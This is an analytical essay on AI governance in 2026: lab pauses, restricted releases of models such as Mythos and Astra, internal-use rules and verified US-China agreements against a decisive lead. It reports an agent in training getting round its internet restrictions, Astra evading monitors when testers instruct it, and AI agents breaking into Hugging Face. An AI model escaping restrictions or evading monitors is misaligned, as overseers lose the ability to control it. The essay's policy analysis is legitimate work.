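Several companies slowed their work in 2026, but each pause covered only part of it. For two weeks in August, OpenAI suspended some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then promised to pause all other training, testing and tool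 use for its most capable models. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses followed failures of control, and OpenAI expected to resume once it had better safeguards. The pauses did not bind anyone else. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, even if companies kept new abilities from the public.

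Anthropic's delay was closer to deliberate pacing. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would use the six weeks or more to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

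Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. Anthropic could lose its place among American companies, but the gap with China would barely change, especially while Google and others continued. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time, since its researchers can keep improving their methods before training starts.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge applied whatever rivals did, so it could have slowed Anthropic even in a close race, which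 is the usual situation for frontier companies.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would know when it had reached the point where it should stop. Embedded evaluators might help it recognize that point, but so far the decision remains with Anthropic, which would lose its lead by stopping.

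## Does it help to delay, restrict or share deployment?

Pacing in Parrack's sense slows research while deployment continues. A company can instead keep training new models at the same speed but release them to the public later. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities still grow just as fast.

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, Anthropic's scientists used its unrestricted Mythos 5 model to speed up protein design roughly tenfold. If testing before release takes eight months instead of two, a developer has such a model to itself for six more months, and may use it to help build the next one before customers get access.

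Delaying deployment slows some routes to dominance more than others. A company that hopes to outgrow its competitors needs revenue, and it loses some each month its best model is off the market. Someone plotting a coup from inside the company doesn't need customers, and neither does an intelligence agency with its own copy of the model. Delay therefore does least to slow coups and cyberattacks, which are already the fastest routes.

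### The restricted releases of 2026

Since June, Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, have identical weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use and blocks risky tasks in biology and hacking. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. In the first pair, Fable 5 passed risky requests to an older, weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Anthropic uses these safeguards to prevent misuse. It judged that the 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

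OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after the 5.1 pair. Astra was its first model at the level it calls Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wanted to guard against criminals using the model and against the model acting without permission. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version will check code for weaknesses but refuses to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. A small group of testers got fuller access. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that they include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name.

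Figures for an earlier OpenAI model show how wide such a gap in access can be. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes an internal test in which the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced hacking requests, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent. Sol completed only 2 per cent for users in Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security workers. Most of the difference between the two models probably comes from which requests they refuse, since OpenAI built the restricted model on Sol. But the test shows that approval may mean little without access to the upper tier, Daybreak Red.

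The two companies' restrictions could fail in different ways. Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, a user who found a reliable way to bypass Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos. OpenAI's specialised models have had extra training, so a user who tricked the public model would still lack some of the specialised models' abilities.

Fear of such a trick led the US government to order Anthropic on 12 June to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Nordqvist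 (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, notes that officials had not publicly explained how they chose them.

Foreign defenders fared worse. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for testing software with an earlier version, Mythos Preview. After the order, ENISA learned it could no longer have access, while companies such as the American firm Dragos kept theirs, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The government later lifted the controls, but tbreak reports that when Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic again limited it to a set of American organisations.

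These restrictions reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but they let a company and one government decide who gets its full abilities. The Next Web criticises OpenAI's safety framework for governing how capable a model is but not "who gets the keys". Glasswing's roughly 200 participants are a much broader group than the handful of officials or executives who might use exclusive access to stage a coup. They include competing companies, and some of them would probably notice and object if the model's owner used it against them. But the owner could withdraw access from almost all of them in a crisis.

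### Six more months before release

ChinaTalk considers what would happen to the American lead if companies kept building at full speed but tested each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months of progress from distillation and other ways of following American models. If American companies hold their models back for six more months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the delay would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it.

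ChinaTalk estimates that an American company releases a model about two months after finishing it, and that Chinese developers match the model seven months after its release, in month 9 counting from when it was finished. Delaying the release by another six months would move it to month 8. The table shows when Chinese developers would match the model, depending on how closely their progress follows American releases.

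| How far Chinese progress depends on American releases | Chinese match | Gap after public release | Gap after the model was finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | month 9 | 7 months | 9 months |
| Extra delay, entirely dependent | month 15 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Extra delay, half dependent | month 12 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extra delay, not dependent at all | month 9 | 1 month | 9 months |

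The delay does not shorten the true lead in any of these cases. In the last row, anyone comparing released models would conclude that China had almost caught up, even though the American developer would be as far ahead as before. The US government might respond by speeding up. In the second row, the public gap looks unchanged, but the developer has sole access to its model for longer than any lead over China that researchers have measured between released models.

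Events in late 2026 partly support the idea that Chinese developers depend on American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and quotes an unnamed source who blames this partly on better American defences against distillation. Z.AI released a smaller update instead, claiming that a new design let it match models several times larger. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month, so the effects will be hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the loss of American outputs to slow updates between flagship models first. The flagships need huge pretraining runs, which a chip shortage affects more. If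 he is right, a longer wait before American releases would slow Chinese developers less than the second row suggests.

Governments can impose such delays. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out an approval system. The United States has been moving in the same direction. The podcast quotes Dean Ball, who describes American policy as "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models". But such a regime can make dominance harder to prevent, because the developer and the officials who examine the model can learn what it does months before anyone else.

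### Giving defenders a head start

If a model is too dangerous to release, its developer can first give it to people who will use it to repair the systems it might attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* argues for this on the grounds that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. Early access shortens the response time in the basic condition. It does not reduce the developer's lead, but it makes that lead less useful for hacking.

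OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to its Daybreak Red customers in November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model had already found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI spent $1.2 million preparing patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, or about $1,270 per potential flaw.

Installing the patches takes longer. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and according to *China's Mythos Moment*, the think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model of the same standard in February 2027. That would give defenders about ten months. A browser can update itself overnight, but a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown. An operator that needs a year would still be exposed when the Chinese model arrived.

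Developers also have to decide who counts as a defender. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead (this is Hugging Face's own account, reported by Forlini). Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who have stripped the safeguards from open models. Some approved defenders are also attackers, which is a more serious objection where dominance is concerned. The US government both protects networks and breaks into them, and a flaw that one of its agencies finds is useful for attack until somebody fixes it. Early access makes a decisive advantage less likely only if recipients have to report the flaws they find.

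Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. People would deliberately speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, favouring those that do not need a central authority to run them. His examples include secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. If most public buildings already had good air filters, an AI system that designed a new virus would have much less to threaten people with. Every would-be ruler would therefore take longer to turn a breakthrough into a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody would have to know in advance who the leader will be.

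Some defences, such as missile shields, also make it safer to strike first, so accelerating them could help create the advantage Buterin wants to prevent. Air filters and secure software are safer choices because they protect people without helping anyone disarm a rival. But they take years to install, so governments would have to start well before the breakthrough.

### Sharing the income, the shares or the weights

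Benefit sharing would give other people part of what AI earns without giving them the technology. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away a share of any profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output, which is now roughly a trillion dollars a year. Rivals who expect a share have less to lose by coming second, and so less reason to race or to attack the leader, though the promise changes neither the lead nor the conversion time. But rivals would need the money most when the leader had become too strong for anyone to make it pay. Factories or chips located in the recipient's country would be harder to take back than a yearly payment would be to stop, but a leader might refuse to send them because they would also help the recipient catch up.

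Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes instead that people, funds and governments around the world be able to buy shares in the companies developing AGI, which would operate under the ordinary laws of their home country. This could start immediately, since stock markets and company law already exist. The leading company would keep its lead and could move just as fast, but many of the shareholders who profited from its success would live in rival countries, and they could vote against using the technology to dominate those countries.

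A share does not always bring much control, however. Suppose a founder owns 15 per cent of a company in shares that carry ten votes each, and investors around the world own the other 85 per cent with one vote each. The founder then has:

150 / (150 + 85) ≈ 64 per cent of the votes

The home government could also take over the company or forbid it to pay foreign shareholders, and would be most tempted to do so when AI could make it dominant. Wide ownership is therefore more useful for spreading wealth under a government that respects property rights than for restraining a government that ignores them. People too poor to invest would gain nothing unless someone bought shares for them.

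Publishing a model's weights is the fullest form of sharing. It almost eliminates the lead in that model, and because nobody can withdraw access afterwards, it protects users against the kind of sudden loss that ENISA suffered. The main objection is misuse, because publication can't be undone. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June because the model ran on computers under its control. If the weights had been public, neither Anthropic nor the government could have recalled the copies, and anyone with enough skill could have trained the safeguards out of them. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, one malicious user among millions might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

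Releasing a model's weights also does not change which country has more compute, so a breakthrough in hacking or weapons design would still be more useful to the country with more chips, although the other could study it and prepare. Whoever publishes first also decides for everyone else whether the model becomes widely available. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* sketches three ways Beijing might handle a model as strong as Mythos: let companies release it openly, limit it to chosen defenders, or nationalise AI development. If a Chinese company published such weights, further American restrictions on models of that strength would mainly hamper law-abiding users.

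### Rules for use inside the company

These proposals have little effect while the public, and often the government, do not know that a model exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned that a company could accumulate power unnoticed by automating its research with unreleased models. It recommended rules on who inside a company may use such models and for what, and more openness with governments about internal use.

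The companies have adopted some controls of their own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation for Astra, monitoring of everything it does, and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. These measures protect the company from its model, but they do little to stop its managers from using the model against others, because the managers choose the tasks and could relax the rules.

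California has gone further than most governments. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects safety employees who report serious dangers.

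The summaries are due every three months, which is about as long as one top American company's lead over its nearest rival. A company could therefore start using a breakthrough the day after filing one summary and lose its lead before the next was due. The summaries are not public, and a violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to be required to file them.

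The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves a bigger gap. It covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company that quietly used an unreleased model to get years ahead of everyone else might have nothing to report. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, the actor best placed to turn a breakthrough into military power. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, because its duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models that companies put on the market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses.

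A rule aimed at the hidden period before release would apply from the first day a developer uses a new model for serious work. The developer might have a week to report what the model can do and how much compute it is devoting to the model, and a month to give access to outside evaluators and competing defenders. The public would not need access, so the rule would add less risk of misuse than an early release, though each extra user would be another target for spies. Most of the hidden period would then shrink to weeks. But if the reports went only to the president's staff, the rule would move the advantage from the developer to the government. Also sending them to a legislative committee and an independent regulator would make it harder for any one office to act on them alone.

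## Could rivals keep each other level under a verified agreement?

A reporting law works only inside the country that passes it. If an American company told its own government about a breakthrough, the Chinese government would learn nothing from the report and would have as much reason to race as before. The two governments could instead agree to keep their AI at the same level and inspect each other to check that they have.

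The most detailed plan for this is *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. The group presents its scenario for the years to 2040 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the group was still revising the text in late September, so published figures do not always match.

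Plan A would affect every part of the basic condition. Open research would shorten the leader's lead, inspections would give rivals earlier warning, and a limit on growth would lengthen the time needed to convert a breakthrough into a decisive advantage.

### Finding and watching the chips

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would start. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check the deliveries. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through sales records. Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other could inspect.

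*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Inspections could start immediately, but each government would have to let its rival's inspectors in. Alternatively, chips could prove their location remotely, for example by answering coded messages from a server at a known place. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away.

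Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less communication between chips. Network taps and power sensors could help tell the two apart. Astral Codex Ten expects suitable equipment to take one or two years to develop. The summary of an interview with Kokotajlo in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars, and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. Time is therefore a bigger obstacle than money, and if the two governments signed in a hurry, they would have to rely on visits and cameras at first.

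Smuggling is a bigger problem, because smugglers have good reason not to keep honest sales records. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, totalling tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. One $120 million order contained 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where these chips are either. It could then sign an agreement in good faith, fail to account for thousands of chips and look as if it were cheating. He favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them, because poorly enforced controls encourage a trade that neither government can see.

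### Open research under a common ceiling

Under Plan A, companies would publish how they train their models and release running logs of the work in their research data centres. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies would keep their models' weights secret so that nobody could remove the safeguards.

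Kokotajlo prefers public logs to monthly visits by government auditors. A company might do forbidden work in the month between visits, or pass off dangerous research as harmless. Rival companies and foreign governments could examine public logs immediately, and they would have the expertise and motive to spot a violation.

The two governments would also set a common limit on how capable any model may be. In the scenario, they start raising it together in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the best human experts. Companies could still compete for customers below the limit.

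The common limit avoids the main danger of slowing everyone equally, which is that it can give the leader more time to use its advantage. A leader that reaches the limit seven months ahead has to wait there while the others catch up, and published methods would help them catch up sooner.

But the limit would apply to how capable each model is, not to how many copies a country runs. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, as Parrack estimates, it could run nine times as many copies of equally good models. Kokotajlo says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but not its lead in compute, and that Plan A would lock in some of that advantage as a concession to Washington. A country with nine times as many AIs working as engineers could still design weapons faster, so equal models would not be enough to keep the two countries level.

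The limit also depends on agreement about what is dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company working on AI that learns quickly on the job. American officials consider this too risky, but the Chinese regulator disagrees. The logs would expose the dispute, and the two governments would then have to settle it by ordinary bargaining. His greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

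### Limiting growth

Two countries with equally good AI could still grow at different rates. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the United States grows by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent. American output is then multiplied by 2.5 each year and Chinese output by 2, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.25. After ten years:

1.25^10 ≈ 9.3

If the two economies had started at the same size, the American one would now be about nine times as large as its rival and could easily overpower it. This is a faster version of Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the others without a war.

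Plan A therefore confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all member countries would monitor much as they monitor data centres. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, quotes the other terms. Each country may at most quadruple its production of robots and compute every year. In 2032 the United States is capped at 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. Companies trade permits under the cap, for around $200,000 per robot.

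A common limit on growth rates would keep the countries level only if they all reached it. Suppose one country quadruples its stock of robots every year while the other manages a factor of 3.5. After five years, the ratio between them has grown by:

(4 / 3.5)^5 ≈ 1.95

One country would have nearly doubled its relative strength without breaking any rule. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to limit the gap between the two countries' totals.

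Inspectors could probably enforce such limits on chips, because so few factories make them. Limits on robots would be harder to enforce, since thousands of companies make the motors, gears and batteries. Manufacturers would also have a reason to cheat, because hiding 1,000 robots would save $200 million on permits. But a few thousand hidden robots would matter little among 80 million. A country that wanted a decisive advantage would need to hide tens of millions, along with the mines and power stations to support them, and satellites would probably reveal construction on that scale.

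Agreeing on the limits may be harder than enforcing them. According to the review, the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate because there is no obvious formula. Allowing each country the same number of robots per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a cap based on how many robots each country already has. Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as a robot. A self-driving car might count, and so might an ordinary factory outside the zones that gradually puts its machines under AI control.

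The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. That seems reasonable while growth is still slow, but each year of delay would give the faster-growing country more to lose by accepting a limit.

### How much a hidden project could do

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent could supply a *covert project*, an AI programme hidden from the inspectors. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

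In the scenario's branch on cheating, the Chinese government builds a covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station, with chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need up to 350 megawatts before cooling, which explains the choice of a power station.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Half a million is 0.25 per cent of 200 million, not 1.5 per cent. Half a million would be 1.5 per cent of China's chips if China owned about a sixth of the world's total, but Parrack's ratio of nine to one gives China a tenth at most. If a covert project could collect 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, it would have 3 million.

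The difference matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario do AI research. Suppose these 100 million could reach superintelligence in one year at full speed, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies. A covert project with 500,000 chips would then need:

√(100 million / 500,000) = √200 ≈ 14 years

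A covert project with 3 million chips would need less than six years. The square-root rule is based on a much smaller gap in compute and may not hold here, so this calculation is only a check on the group's more detailed model. It suggests that "more than a decade" is plausible for the smaller project but optimistic for the larger one. The calculation also treats the open research as a single project. If five companies shared the chips equally and each could reach superintelligence in a year, the smaller covert project would need only about six years.

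Smuggling makes even the smaller figure look less secure. If smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024 alone, a government could collect the equivalent of 500,000 H100s within a few years. It would still have to gather them in one place unnoticed.

Kokotajlo answers that worries about covert projects should make people more afraid of having no agreement. If a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could probably do it in months. That is a good reason to prefer an agreement to a race, but it does not slow the covert project, which would overtake the open projects while they were held at the ceiling.

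A covert project that succeeded would still have to turn its breakthrough into a decisive strategic advantage. It would have 500,000 chips, compared with the 5 billion that the United States alone could have in 2032, and inspectors would be watching for the factories it needed to make weapons. It would be most dangerous if it used hacking or biological weapons, which need little production.

### If someone finds a better method

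Plan A's estimate also assumes that a covert project cannot make up for its lack of chips with better methods. But the agreement would make the leading companies' research public, so anyone running a hidden data centre could copy their methods.

The table extends the calculation above to cases where a new method lets each chip do 10 or 100 times as much useful work and the covert project has the method from the start.

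| Hidden chips | Existing methods | 10 times more efficient | 100 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 4.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 million | 5.8 years | 1.8 years | 7 months |

The open projects would benefit from the new method too, but the ceiling would stop them from using it to go further. A large enough breakthrough would therefore leave the two governments with little time to find the covert project or abandon the ceiling.

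The AI Futures Project tries to reduce this danger by having member countries hold back research into new algorithms. Most improvement would then come from larger training runs, which a covert project could not copy because it would lack the chips. In the online discussion of the project's plan, one reader argued that this would not be enough, because researchers who talk and publish freely would probably find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and to station Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

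Another participant objected that if only the two governments knew about a very efficient method, either could run it without the other finding out. This is a serious problem for preventing dominance, because these two governments are the best placed to turn such a method into military power. Publishing the method would at least warn everyone else, but it would also give it to every other covert project. Openness therefore works better for small improvements than for one very large one.

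People disagree about how likely such a breakthrough is. One commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, meaning that it helps little without large amounts of compute. If so, most published research would be of limited use to a hidden project.

### Matching rivals or stopping everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes to stop dangerous progress altogether. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The restrictions would stay until development could continue without the risks that MIRI fears, such as human extinction.

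The coalition would measure a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary calculations it takes, and would verify the limit by tracking chips and checking what they do. By itself, such a limit would weaken as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a run of the same size would achieve after three years what had once taken a run 27 times as large:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

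MIRI's agreement would therefore also ban research that produces better methods or makes violations harder to detect. This addresses the danger of an efficient algorithm more directly than Plan A does. But officials can count chips in a data centre far more easily than they can police ideas that a researcher works out at home.

The AI Futures Project describes a similar option, called Plan S, in which all major nations ban AI research, making progress at least ten times slower. According to the independent review, a ban and social disapproval probably could not slow research that much without intrusive surveillance. Kokotajlo considers a complete stop a serious alternative, particularly for people who do not trust regulators to judge which research is safe.

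Either agreement could prevent a decisive lead by holding the leader in place. Growth would be much slower under MIRI's halt, so there would be less need to limit robots. However, a covert project would be more dangerous during a halt, because its rivals would still be using today's models and a much smaller project might overpower them. Under Plan A, a hidden superintelligence would face rivals with billions of chips and AI as good as the best human experts. MIRI's halt may also have to last longer, because researchers would have less capable AI to help them make superintelligence safe.

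### If the agreement breaks down

A halt has one advantage if the agreement fails. Plan A lets countries go on building data centres, so they would start a new race with far more chips than before. Suppose superintelligence was a year away when they signed. With 100 times as many chips, the square-root rule would reduce that year to a little over a month:

12 months / √100 = 1.2 months

Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder". The robots would add to the danger because building equipment is the slowest step in most of the routes to dominance, and by then each country would have tens of millions of robots ready to build it. Both the takeoff and the conversion could therefore be much faster than if nobody had signed the agreement.

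Kokotajlo proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. Chinese chips might need a regular code from the United States to keep working, and American chips might need one from China. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could shut down or seize the other's new chips without bombing its territory, and both would return roughly to where they had started.

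Davidson doubts that a government would destroy the chips, since its rival would respond in kind and both economies would depend on them by then. A country might therefore break the agreement, expecting that nobody would dare to retaliate. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He wants destruction to do so much damage that governments would use it only to stop something they feared more. He also argues that even if the agreement were broken, several years of slower, more open research would have been worthwhile.

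Davidson would rather limit the number of chips and let software improve, which would leave less fuel for a sudden race. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but points out that governments can destroy chips and cannot make people forget an algorithm. Better software would also help covert projects. Limiting chips is therefore safer if the agreement seems more likely to collapse openly than to be broken in secret, and limiting algorithms is safer if secret cheating seems more likely.

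### What each side would gain

Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo calls open research a serious concession to China, and thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

He gives American officials three reasons to accept anyway. They might lose control of superintelligent AI, a president or chief executive might use it to become a dictator, and other countries might go to war rather than let the United States get it first. He argues that all three should worry Americans outside the small group that expects to control the AI. But the people who would have to sign the agreement are in that group. The agreement would be meant to take away some of the American government's ability to dominate the world, and according to the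 independent review, the government would probably be uncomfortable with that.

China may not want the bargain either. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably expect to overtake the United States in the long run and do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. He thinks they would become interested if they concluded that the American advantage in compute would last and that superintelligence was only a few years away. The best time for a deal would then be when American leaders are frightened of AI and Chinese leaders are pessimistic about catching up, but the two may not happen at the same time.

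Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. The team that wrote it has run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments and companies in an AI crisis. In quite a few, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. These games suggest that players will consider extreme measures in an emergency, but real governments have more to lose. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

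An agreement would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear missiles held for decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement signed in 2029 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. If each new term had an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance of reaching 2040 would be:

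0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent

Chips and methods will also keep improving, so a model that needs a huge data centre today may eventually need only as many computers as a university has, and inspectors could not find every group of computers that size. For these reasons, Plan A aims to finish within ten to twenty years.

Kokotajlo expects the agreement to grow more stable, because each year both countries would have more to lose if it collapsed. The scenario has reliable lie detectors by the late 2030s, which would let leaders prove that they are not cheating. The independent reviewer gives these about a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time. The detectors could not help in the first years, when trust would be lowest.

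### Power shared by two governments

An agreement that stopped either country from dominating the other might let the two jointly dominate everyone else. Under Plan A, they would control the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten describes other governments as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Pimpale's warning that a treaty could give its members' collective leadership a decisive advantage applies here.

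Kokotajlo gives other countries a larger role. He expects most major countries to join the agreement within a year or two, and under his proposal each government would regulate its own companies instead of answering to a single world regulator. Open research would let companies in many countries reach the ceiling. Countries that hosted data centres could also demand inspection rights or part-ownership.

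These measures would spread knowledge more reliably than power. A government in Brazil or India could read every published method and still have too few chips to use them. Countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, have the most bargaining power. Their position would be strongest before the two powers signed, because they could then refuse to cooperate unless they received real votes.

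Power might also become concentrated within each country. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why an American government that considered AI dangerous enough for a deal with China would leave it to private companies, when the government could legally take them over. If both governments did so, dozens of competing developers could become two state programmes. Kokotajlo suggests giving the president power to regulate AI under the supervision of a congressional committee or the Supreme Court, but China has no comparable institution that could overrule its leader.

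### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the following day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

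An incident channel could help governments respond faster if a hacking agent crossed a border or one country mistook an accident for an attack. Neither government would learn from it how many chips the other has. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

Some of that preparation does not need Chinese consent. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who has them and how they are used. The checks are meant to enforce export controls, but they would also leave fewer missing chips to find under a later agreement.

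## Would threats or promises stop a leader from using its advantage?

Until the two governments agree on limits, the one falling behind can try to protect itself by threatening to sabotage the leader's AI projects or by relying on a promise from the leader not to abuse its advantage. Either protection has to work before the advantage is complete, because afterwards that government may be unable to carry out the threat or enforce the promise.

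### Why a rival might attack early

A government that expects a rival to dominate it later has a reason to attack now, while it still can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call a leader's use of AI to threaten another country's survival "trampling." They argue that a government afraid of this might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

A simple calculation shows when an attack would look worthwhile:

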